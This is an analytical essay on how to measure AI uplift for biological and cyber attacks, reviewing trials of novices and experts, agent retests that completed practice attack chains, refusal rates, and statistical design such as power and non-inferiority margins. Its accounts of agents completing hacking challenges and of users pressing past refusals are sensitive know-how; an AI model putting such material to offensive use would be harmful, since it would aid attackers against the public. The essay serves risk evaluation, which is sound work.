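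The medical figures show that a model can score nearly 95% alone and still give its users no advantage over a search engine. They are not a good estimate of how much of a model's ability a determined attacker would fail to use, because an attacker would probably resemble Zhang's participants more than Bean's, who received £2.25 for assessing an imaginary patient.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a second AI model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Across the ten scenarios, their scores had no relationship to real people's scores, so they couldn't be used to predict which scenarios people would find hard to diagnose. These results are a good reason not to trust simulated novices until someone has checked them against real people, even though simulation would save evaluators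 a lot of money.

### From 77 participants to 12 successes

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND looked for the same kind of losses in the Active Site trial by studying the AI arm's transcripts, laboratory notebooks and study records. They began with the DNA-assembly task, on which the AI arm had done slightly worse than the internet arm. Before doing the bench work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied collection and a method that suited those materials. These choices required no manual skill, so the analysts expected models to be especially useful in making them.

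Choosing the correct materials appears to have been much harder than the trial's original figures suggested. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 56 asked for the correct ones, but many of them had also asked for others. The evidence comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who used the notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage reached in the AI arm | People | Share of the previous stage |
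|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 0.78 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 0.55 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 0.88 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 0.41 |

Multiplying the four shares gives the overall success rate of about 16%. Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded at the bench, or 21%. The new coding almost doubles that rate, to 41%, so practical skill was a smaller barrier than it had seemed.

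If 90% of the 60 people who requested materials had made both choices correctly, 54 would have reached the bench work with a plan that could succeed. At the same success rate of 12 in 29, about 22 of them would have finished, or 29% of the AI arm. The internet arm's success rate was 18.4%, so the risk ratio for this task would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.6. That difference would probably still not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size.

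However, the 41% might not hold for the extra people. It comes from only 29 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 59%, which would mean 14 to 32 successes. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able than the others. If so, people who had simply received better advice would succeed less often.

Using each person's last attempt probably raises the rate too. Someone who succeeded could stop, so their last attempt shows the right choices. Someone who started with the right materials, made a mistake at the bench and then switched to the wrong materials counts as having chosen wrongly, so the calculation leaves out their failure at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that the success rate at this stage "could be as high as 41%".

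However, people who had the right plan from the start would have had more time to practise it. Participants could submit several samples a day and usually got the test results back within 24 hours, so a few extra weeks could have helped. On balance, 22 looks somewhat optimistic, but there is little doubt about the direction of the change.

### Better answers to poor questions

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make. In their illustration, a 2025 model recommends the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model gets both right. The older models were also much less reliable when the prompt was poor.

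Novices often write poor prompts, as Bean's transcripts show. A model that can work out the right answer from a vague question reduces the resulting loss, even if the user has learned nothing. Some apparent user errors are therefore weaknesses of the model, and can disappear with the next release.

The analysts reasonably expect future trials with more advanced models to find greater uplift, but comparing the models' answers tests only one step in the cycle of asking, acting and asking again. Nobody in the trial acted on the 2026 answers. A correct answer on the first day would also have changed what participants did and asked next, so the old transcripts can't show how the following weeks would have gone.

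### Missing skill or wrong advice

Some people took the trial's results as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The reanalysis seems at first to favour the second explanation. Of the 65 people in the AI arm who failed at DNA assembly, 31 had the wrong materials or method, 17 had the right materials and method but failed at the bench, and 17 never requested materials.

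But many of the 31 would have failed at the bench anyway, so it's more informative to consider fixing one stage at a time. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and the success rate at the bench had stayed at 41%, about 25 would have succeeded. If the choices had stayed the same and everyone with a workable plan had done the bench work perfectly, 29 would have succeeded. Either change would have more than doubled the 12 successes, so the two barriers were about equally important on this task. Removing either barrier helps fewer people while the other remains.

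A failure at either stage could have more than one cause. A participant could choose the wrong materials because the model gave bad advice, because he hadn't given it enough information, or because he ignored a correct answer. A failure at the bench could come from inexperience or from faulty instructions. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so bad advice caused some of the wrong choices, but the counts alone don't show how many of the 31.

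Participants in the internet arm had no chatbot to mislead them and succeeded about as often as those who had one. Wrong advice therefore better explains why the models didn't help than it shows that they did harm. People searching the web must have made plenty of mistakes too.

Good advice may also partly replace experience. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions from the models for growing cells, the hands-on task where AI seemed to help most.

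This makes it hard to explain the trial's results by a lack of tacit knowledge alone. Missing skill still caused some of the failures, and it may last longer as a barrier than the model's errors, because developers can correct those errors for every user at once, while each novice has to learn to do the work.

### When an agent does the steps

An AI agent can search for information, write and run a program, read the error message and try again. When the work takes place entirely on a computer, most of these steps no longer go through the operator. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work by themselves.

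AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether agents can re-create specialist software from limited public information. Because no novice has to understand the agent's intermediate results or pass them on, the model's solo performance is a fairly good estimate of what an unskilled operator could get from it, unlike in Bean's study.

Some of the loss remains even when an agent does the whole task. The operator still has to specify the goal and supply any information that only they have, much as a patient has to mention the right symptoms. The agent can also make mistakes, as the models did on Zhang's molecular biology questions, where they scored only about 0.49 on their own.

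An agent may be worse than a person at escaping a mistake if it checks its work using the same false belief that caused the mistake. It could then try and check hundreds of times without getting any closer. Running a program can reveal the mistake because it checks the work independently. Without a human operator, the agent also loses the occasional useful correction, like those some of Bean's participants made.

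People still do most of the physical work in a laboratory. GovAI describes early examples in which AI directs the design of experiments and humans carry them out, and it describes automated laboratories as a further possibility. Even if an agent had given all 77 people in the AI arm the right materials and a workable method, a 41% success rate at the bench would have produced only about 32 successes.

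The agent also needs information about what happened at the bench. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "the last hurdle for AI scientists", describes a benchmark that OpenAI released in November to test how well models interpret laboratory images and instrument readings. Its 100 tasks come from real experiments. A model that does well on them could tell a novice what went wrong without relying on the novice's description. The novice would still have to take a usable picture and repeat the work.

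## The skill of the operator

The same model can help one person a great deal and another hardly at all, partly because people differ in their knowledge of the subject and their skill in using AI. A virologist who has never used a chatbot has only the first, while an office worker who directs AI agents all day may have only the second. Persistence, money and access to equipment also affect what an operator can achieve, and they don't depend on either kind of skill. For example, a wealthy novice can hire the expertise he lacks. The Active Site trial gave all its novices the same laboratory, so it couldn't measure how much it matters to have one already.

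### Skill in the subject and skill with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found that the ability to solve problems alone and the ability to solve them with AI are related but separate. In their data, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models. The highest estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.64, so the people who did best alone weren't always those who did best with a model. People who were better at working out what information the model had did better when working with it, but had no advantage alone.

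Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a task closer to the dangerous ones, following 41 people, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour hacking contest with access to an AI assistant. Of those who reported little knowledge of security but a lot of experience with AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those who had neither solved at most one challenge. Only three people had knowledge of security without experience of AI, and two of them also solved at most one.

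This suggests that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of skill in the subject. But the groups were small and the participants rated themselves. The scale for AI experience also counted how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so it probably measured some security skill too.

In the contestants' conversations with the assistant, the more experienced AI users succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to it, compared with 27% for the less experienced, and they more often broke a problem into steps. Novice AI users accounted for 91% of the errors caused by safeguards, so the number of refusals in a trial depends partly on how experienced its participants are with AI. One novice triggered a refusal by bluntly asking for a target's social security number.

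Persistence helped only some people. Several of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the assistant the same challenge without adding any information, which rarely worked. One participant with no background in security asked the assistant to explain what she didn't understand, used the answers in her next requests, and finished with the second-highest score among the complete beginners.

### Two predictions about who gains most

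A model might help novices most, because it supplies knowledge that experts already have. Or it might help experts most, because they can ask precise questions, spot wrong answers and act on correct ones. There is some evidence for each possibility.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each, one with AI help and one without. With AI, the novices' rate of understanding, measured in points per minute, rose by about 98% and became statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rate. The experts gained little, and incorrect answers from the models sometimes misled them. However, the novices had two years' experience on average, so the result may not apply to complete beginners.

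By contrast, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early biology study, found a larger gain for experts than for students. In the study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts also had a special version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one, so the experts' larger gain could have come from the missing safeguards instead of their training.

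In 2024, Meta ran a hacking study with 62 of its own employees, 31 experts and 31 novices, and found no significant gain for either group from using its largest model at the time. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes how the company sorted the participants, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the result.

Differences in task difficulty could explain some of this disagreement. Suppose a model triples everyone's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The invented figures below show the effect on an easier task and a harder one.

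| Task | Operator | Success without the model | Success with the model | Gain in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Novice | 30% | 56% | 26 | 1.9 |
| Easier | Expert | 90% | 96% | 6 | 1.1 |
| Harder | Novice | 1% | 3% | 2 | 2.9 |
| Harder | Expert | 30% | 56% | 26 | 1.9 |

The model gives novices and experts the same help, but on the easier task novices appear to gain more. On the harder task experts gain far more percentage points, although the risk ratio is still larger for novices. Making a weapon is a hard task, so if models help in roughly this way, most of the percentage-point gain would go to people who are already skilled.

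Another explanation, from Riedl and Weidmann, is that the two predictions concern different skills. In their data, AI narrowed by about 59% the gap between people who were strong and weak at solving problems alone, but it helped people more if they were good at working with it. A model can therefore reduce the advantage of knowing the subject while increasing the advantage of knowing how to use AI. Their participants answered short questions, however, so it's uncertain whether the pattern would hold over weeks of work.

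### The RAND cyberattack trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial to compare skill levels on a dangerous task, in this case hacking. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are less skilled than expert hackers.

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants in different skill tiers, from novices to people with a technical background. Half had access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges.

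The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps that made up a complete attack on a practice system. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated uplift for completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant in any skill tier.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues fairly describe this as limited evidence that novices gain more. If each of the four groups had about 39 people and a completion rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gap between these gains would run from about −18 to 44 points. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on this chain, as the expert did on the easier task in the table above.

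Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster than those without it. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI let some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would have raised the AI group's average, and the true speed-up for a given novice would be larger than 2.2 times.

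Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This could matter outside the trial, where most people who consider an attack probably give up early or never begin. A model that helps them get started could increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. The trial couldn't measure the number of attempts because the organisers assigned everyone the task.

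Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the help people could get despite the safeguards, whereas the Active Site trial ran with the safety classifiers off. If novices run into more refusals, as they did in the hacking contest, the safeguards may have reduced their gains more than those of the technical participants.

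### The same challenges with an AI agent

The trial's results were out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) describes a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process froze.

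No novices took part in this test, so the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the operator had so little left to do. The main barrier for a beginner would be installing and running the agent, which takes some skill with AI and computers but none in security. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports a similar change in observed misuse, where orchestration now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk actors more than technical skill does.

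Skill still seems to matter when the task is less clearly defined. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for an eight-hour test on a practice company network. The researchers paired participants by experience in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One person in each pair could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and the other had no AI. Participants earned points based on the number and severity of the weaknesses they found.

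| Who did the test | Average score | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people without AI | 26.75 | 3 |
| 20 people with AI | 65.95 | 13 |
| The agent alone, one run | 76 | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Yet the highest score, 158, went to someone without AI, and the best score with AI was 135. The agent alone beat the average score of the people using it, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network. People using the agent often got further, so they seem to have added something the points don't fully measure.

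This is good evidence that people with experience can gain a lot from a current agent. It doesn't show whether they gain more than novices would, because the trial had no separate novice group. The evidence of the agent's failure also comes from a single run with one model, and a stronger model might have reached the internal network without help.

### Time to learn

Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner at an AI company who expected someone completely new to AI to show little uplift because "they don't know how to use the tool", but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about AI. Nobody has tested this expectation over six months on a dangerous task. It is plausible, though, because the novices in the study of eight sets of biology tasks improved with repetition when they had AI and barely improved without it.

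If the practitioner is right, a trial that recruits beginners can measure little uplift from a model that will be much more useful to them later. But if a new model needs almost no skill to use, as the RAND retest suggests for some hacking tasks, six months of practice may add very little.

Researchers have to decide how much to teach participants before a trial starts. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course on using AI. Tang's contestants watched a two-minute video. OpenAI taught its participants how to get the most from the model, then gave them time to practise and ask questions. The amount of teaching changes what the trial estimates. With no course, a trial estimates the effect of access on people at their current skill level, while a long course brings it closer to an efficacy trial.

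A four-hour course gives participants more preparation than most members of the public get, but far less than a determined person could get from several months of daily use, so it's hard to say which real people the participants represent. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience with AI or biology changed the benefit on the cell-growing task, but a trial of that size could easily miss such a difference.

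Paskov's interviewees suggested measuring participants' skill with AI when recruiting them, then balancing it between the arms or adjusting for it in the analysis. This makes the comparison fairer and shows which users the result applies to. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise training too, for instance by giving half of each arm a short course and the other half several months of practice.

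### Whether to test novices or experts

Some critics of novice trials argue that they test the wrong people. Experts can use a new ability as soon as a model has it, while novices may need several more generations of models before they can follow the advice. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a trial, the warning may come years after models began helping experts.

Past attacks give this argument some support. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The cult's biological attacks failed, so its members might have had enough training to use good advice from a model but too little to succeed without it.

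Experts account for more of the added harm than novices when the ratio of their uplift to the novices' uplift is greater than the ratio of novices to experts. The usual reply, that there are far more novices than experts, is therefore not enough to show that novices add more harm. In the invented example used earlier, 1,000 novices gaining 0.1 percentage points each added one extra success, while 20 experts gaining 10 points each added two. Each expert gained 100 times as much as a novice, but there were only 50 times as many novices. With 2,000 novices the two groups would have added the same amount, and with more than that the novices would have added more.

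A rough calculation for the United States suggests that uplift to novices would add far more successes than uplift to experts. Suppose 200,000 of the country's 300 million people have doctorates in biology, and one person in a million would kill on a huge scale given the chance. That makes about 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous experts, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. With the same uplifts as before, the novices would add 0.3 successes and the experts 0.02.

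But this calculation assumes that training has no effect on whether someone makes a serious attempt. A novice who wants to kill people may never think of using biology, while a trained person knows that it's possible and may have a laboratory. The calculation also treats everyone without a doctorate as a novice, including laboratory technicians and people with a first degree in biology. Groups can recruit the experts they need, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Finally, the calculation counts all successful attacks equally, though one by an expert might do much more harm than one by a novice.

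The reply is therefore a good reason to keep testing novices, but it doesn't answer the argument about warning. Even if novices would eventually cause most of the harm, a trial with trained people could reveal the danger sooner. People with partial expertise may be the most useful participants for such a trial. An expert who can already do the whole task has little room to improve their success rate, while someone who lacks one or two pieces of knowledge could go from probable failure to probable success.

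Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. A scientist three years past her doctorate and the head of a virology laboratory might both qualify, and a small trial could easily end up with stronger people in one arm. Basque's study dealt with this by having each participant do one task with AI and another without it, so that people served as their own controls. This design needs two equally difficult tasks, and solving one must not reveal how to solve the other. Basque and colleagues designed theirs with 13 experienced reverse engineers, and checked afterwards that people without AI did about equally well on both. Two matched tasks in a biology laboratory would take far longer to develop.

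### People who stand in for attackers

Researchers can't recruit the people they are most worried about, whichever skill level they choose. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to volunteer for a study that records everything they type, and researchers couldn't ethically help them practise. Paskov and colleagues report that studies rely instead on students, professionals and other experts, whose motives and circumstances differ from a real attacker's.

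The most obvious difference between study participants and real attackers is motive. Tang's contestants received $10 for taking part, and Basque's participants received a $50 gift card. A person with a strong ideological motive, or a criminal expecting a large payment, would probably try harder. Participants may also stop as soon as their work seems good enough. OpenAI gave its participants five hours, but the median expert and the median student both finished in a little over three.

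A more patient attacker may show more or less uplift, depending on the task. If everyone eventually succeeds at a task, taking 10 days with a model and 20 days without it, a two-week trial would measure an uplift of 100 percentage points. A month-long trial would measure none, even though the model halved the time. If nobody can finish the task in two weeks, the longer trial could reveal an uplift that the shorter one missed.

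Participant selection is another problem. In Meta's study, 141 employees volunteered, 97 met the entry rules and 62 completed both stages. The rules required everyone to be familiar with a Linux terminal, which is used to control a computer by typing commands, so even the novices were technically capable. OpenAI vetted its participants carefully because the subject was sensitive, and its student group was more educated and experienced than the company had intended. Excluding dangerous or unreliable people is sensible, but it removes some of the people who most resemble an attacker.

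Stand-ins can do better than real attackers. They don't have to hide what they are doing or worry about arrest, and in a laboratory study they don't have to obtain the equipment. An attacker might avoid asking a chatbot the most useful questions for fear of being reported, while a participant can ask them freely. So researchers can't assume that results from stand-ins underestimate what real attackers could do.

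Researchers could test how much some of these differences matter by randomly varying the bonus for success and the time allowed, in both the AI arm and the control arm. If uplift stayed about the same when people had more time and more to gain, it would be safer to apply the result to someone more determined. If it changed a lot, the researchers would at least know whether to correct the estimate up or down.

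## What a finding of no significant uplift shows

A finding of "no significant uplift" means that the confidence interval for a model's effect includes a risk ratio of 1. The trial may have measured the effect precisely and found it close to zero, or it may have measured it too imprecisely to distinguish a useless model from a dangerous one. Suppose two trials each find a ratio of exactly 1. If the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the uplift is probably small. If it runs from 0.3 to 3.5, the model might have more than tripled the success rate, and the trial provides little evidence either way.

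The Active Site trial had only nine successes on its main outcome, five without AI and four with it, so its estimate of AI's effect was imprecise. The interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the control arm's 6.6% rate was accurate, the upper end corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with AI. In its plain-language account, Active Site gives a narrower range of 0.69 to 2.4 and says the data provide "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That range matches the one from the statistical model that pooled all five tasks, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the nine successes.

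The trial is still strong evidence against a fivefold effect on these novices, moderate evidence against a threefold effect and weak evidence against a doubling. A split of five to four is about two and a half times as probable if AI made no difference as it is if AI doubled the success rate. That ratio rises to about seven for a tripling and more than 30 for a fivefold increase.

Forecasters and experts seem to have read the finding in roughly this way. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the results were known and 65 of those again afterwards (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

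### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and falls when researchers require stronger evidence to call a result significant.

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence, so they needed about 75 people in each arm. The forecasters' median predictions were lower, at 12% and 27%, which would have given the trial about 77% power. The superforecasters among them, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave medians of 8% and 16%, which would have put the power below 50%. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

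Success rates in both arms were below 7%. Using the success rate observed in the internet (control) arm, Hong and colleagues estimated the trial's power at about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, and the trial would have failed to detect that increase nearly two times out of three. Given five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result, so any observed ratio of successes below about 2.6 would have been reported as "no significant uplift".

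A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each arm. If *p* is the success rate without the model and *q* the rate with it, then for 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people per arm. The total of 640 is more than four times as many as took part. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Most of the cost was fixed, so a trial four times the size wouldn't cost four times as much, but 640 novices would still need laboratory benches and supervision for eight weeks.

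### Floor effects

The low success rates are an example of a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds and a real difference can't show. The table uses the same formula to give the number of people needed to detect a doubling.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 40 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
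| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Making the task easier can therefore help far more than recruiting more people. But a trial can't find uplift if most people succeed without AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which participants tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Half had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and half had the internet alone. To avoid too many successes without AI, the researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete.

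That advice works when the model has a very large effect. If the effect is modest, few participants in either arm will succeed. In a trial the size of Active Site's, even four successes with AI and none without it would not have been significant (*p* = 0.06). A control success rate of 20% to 40% would leave room for improvement and still produce enough successes to compare the arms.

Designers can't easily hit that range without trying the task out first, and Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials. A repeat of their design might struggle to detect uplift for years. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry's forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the control rate stayed at 6.6% and the AI arm reached 11%, a trial of the same size would have about a 25% chance of detecting the difference.

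Failure on a hard task is weak evidence that a model is safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes "rule-out" thresholds, scores low enough to give high confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Its example is a multiple-choice test that should be much easier than giving real help in a laboratory. A model that fails the test will probably fail at the harder task too. When novices fail at a very hard task in eight weeks, the evidence is much weaker, because they might have succeeded with more time or at a slightly easier task.

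### Could the trial have detected any kind of help?

Drug regulators use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Antidepressants that have worked in other trials often fail to beat a placebo, so if a new one fails, nobody can tell whether the drug or the trial was at fault. To find out, researchers add a third group that takes an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug probably has less effect. If neither does, the trial couldn't have detected an effective drug, and its result provides little evidence about the new one.

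An uplift trial could include a similar check by adding a third arm to the AI and internet-only arms, in which participants have the internet and a human expert who answers questions. Suppose 40% of the people with an expert had completed the core sequence in the Active Site trial. The tasks would then have been achievable for well-advised novices, and the AI arm's 5.2% would have been good evidence that the models were much less useful than an expert. If only 7% had succeeded with an expert, the tasks would have been too hard or the time too short, and the AI arm's result would have been almost no evidence of how useful the models were.

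The extra arm could be as small as 25 participants, each advised by an expert. If their true success rate were 40%, compared with 6.6% among the 76 controls, the study would detect the difference about nine times in ten. The expert should communicate as the model does, in writing and from the participant's descriptions and photographs. A further group with an expert standing beside them would help to show whether failures came from bad advice or from a lack of skills that nobody can teach in writing. The tasks are harmless, so the experts would be doing ordinary laboratory teaching.

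The Los Alamos pilot hints at what such an arm might show. In both groups, an expert gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck, and they then tried again. The number of controls who had completed all the steps rose from one of five to three of five, though practice may explain some of the increase. Because the controls also got help, the study isn't a clean comparison of AI with no AI, and Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the controls' success rate as their true unaided rate.

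A trial that can detect the effect of expert help, which might be very large, could still miss a smaller effect that matters. Active Site's trial was somewhat sensitive on one task, growing cells, where more than half of the controls succeeded and there were signs that AI helped. But this doesn't show that the trial could have detected moderate uplift on the whole sequence of tasks.

### A margin fixed in advance

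Non-inferiority trials can show that an effect is small. Suppose a new antibiotic is easier to take than the old one, and doctors would accept a slightly lower cure rate for that reason. Before the trial, the investigators set a margin, say 5 percentage points. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the drop in cure rate lies below that margin. A small trial with a wide interval fails, so investigators can't get the drug to pass by collecting too little data.

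Applied to uplift, the rule would treat a model as too helpful until the trial excludes an uplift as large as the margin. Active Site's upper bound of 2.62 would pass with a margin of 3 and fail with a margin of 2. (The pooled estimate for a typical task has the same upper bound but measures a different quantity.) The trial can't be counted as a pass at 3, because it was designed to test whether AI helps and had no such margin. Anyone who sets the margin after seeing the 2.62 can choose whether the trial passes.

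Ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes more people than detecting one. If the model doesn't help and 6.6% of people succeed in each arm, a trial needs about 460 people per arm for an 80% chance that the confidence interval for the ratio of success rates will stay below 2. If the model helps a little, with a true ratio of 1.3, the trial needs more than 1,000 per arm. Showing that uplift is small may be impractical for tasks this hard, and developers would do better to use easier tasks than to treat a small trial as reassuring.

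Setting the margin requires a judgment about how much added risk is acceptable, which the trial's data can't supply. Parry's forecasters offer one way to connect the margin to harm. If a future trial found that 5% of controls and 25% of the AI arm succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A major outbreak here is one that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. The extra 0.4 percentage points therefore means at least 400 expected deaths or $4 billion in expected damage that year, depending on which threshold the outbreak meets.

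These figures are guesses about a rare event. A result like that would also suggest that models had become more useful to experts, so the added risk wouldn't all come from novices. Still, the figures suggest that a fivefold margin is much too generous.

A government body should set the margin, with advice from biosecurity experts and the developer, and publish it before recruitment starts. The developer has an interest in a wide margin and would not suffer most of the harm from an outbreak. The scientists who run the trial can say which margins are feasible, but they have no special authority over how much risk the public should accept. *STREAM* asks developers to state which benchmark scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is absent, and whether they chose those scores before testing. The reason for this request, impartiality, applies at least as strongly to trials with people.

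### Why the usual errors are unsafe here

A large sample and a fixed margin deal with imprecision, but they don't deal with bias. The main argument for treating null results from uplift trials with suspicion concerns the direction of that bias:

1. Poor use of the model, leakage to the control arm and dropout usually pull the measured effect towards zero.
2. A smaller measured effect makes a finding of no significant difference more likely.
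3. In a trial of a drug's benefits, such a finding counts against approval. Patients may lose a useful drug, but the error doesn't expose them to a useless one.
4. In a test for danger, the same finding counts in favour of releasing the model or relaxing its safeguards. The error exposes the public to a risk that the test should have found.

It follows that imperfections which make a drug trial cautious make a test for danger unsafe.

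Together, these errors can greatly shrink the measured effect. Suppose a model triples the success rate from 10% to 30% when people use it well. Half the AI arm uses it badly and gains nothing, so that arm's average falls to 20%. A fifth of the controls secretly get the same access, which raises their average to 12%. Then 16% of each arm drops out and is counted as failing. About the same share discontinued or fell below the attendance threshold in the Active Site trial. The measured success rates are now 16.8% and 10.1%, so the ratio has fallen from 3 to about 1.7. A trial would need about 60 people per arm to detect the full effect, but about 400 per arm to detect the reduced one.

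A non-inferiority test would make this worse. With enough participants, the interval around 1.7 would exclude a doubling, and the model would pass even though it tripled the success rate of anyone who used it well. Drug trials have the same problem. If patients in both groups skip their pills, the two drugs look alike, so poor adherence makes the new drug more likely to pass. Regulators therefore usually want an analysis of the patients who followed the protocol as well as one of all patients. An uplift trial should also report both, although the people who follow the protocol may be the most able.

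The third step simplifies the case of drugs, since keeping a good drug off the market can lead to deaths. Regulators knowingly accept that risk when they require drug companies to prove a benefit. The fourth step depends on how an AI developer uses the result. If the developer would keep its strongest safeguards whatever the trial found, a false null result would do little harm. The harm also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, provided misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds uplift. The developer can't do this once it has published the model's weights.

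An estimate of uplift for typical novices should reflect how poorly some of them use the model, but it shouldn't be read as a limit on what a determined attacker could do. Finding no uplift on one route to a weapon also doesn't rule out uplift on the others, as an interviewee told Paskov and colleagues.

### Errors that exaggerate the effect

The first step of the argument includes the word "usually" because some errors have the opposite effect. Participants know whether they have AI, so those with access may work harder because they are excited to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this novelty effect along with "resentful demoralization", in which controls become discouraged because they missed out on AI. Both inflate the measured uplift. Controls may also feel rivalry and try to prove that they can manage without AI, which reduces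 the measured uplift.

Enthusiasm could plausibly produce much of a small effect in a one-day exercise. It probably didn't inflate Active Site's results much, because the participants with AI lost confidence in it over the eight weeks. Enthusiasm also may not always be a distortion, since a real attacker would know he had a chatbot, and the confidence it gave him might keep him going. A control participant's disappointment at not getting the AI has no obvious counterpart outside a trial.

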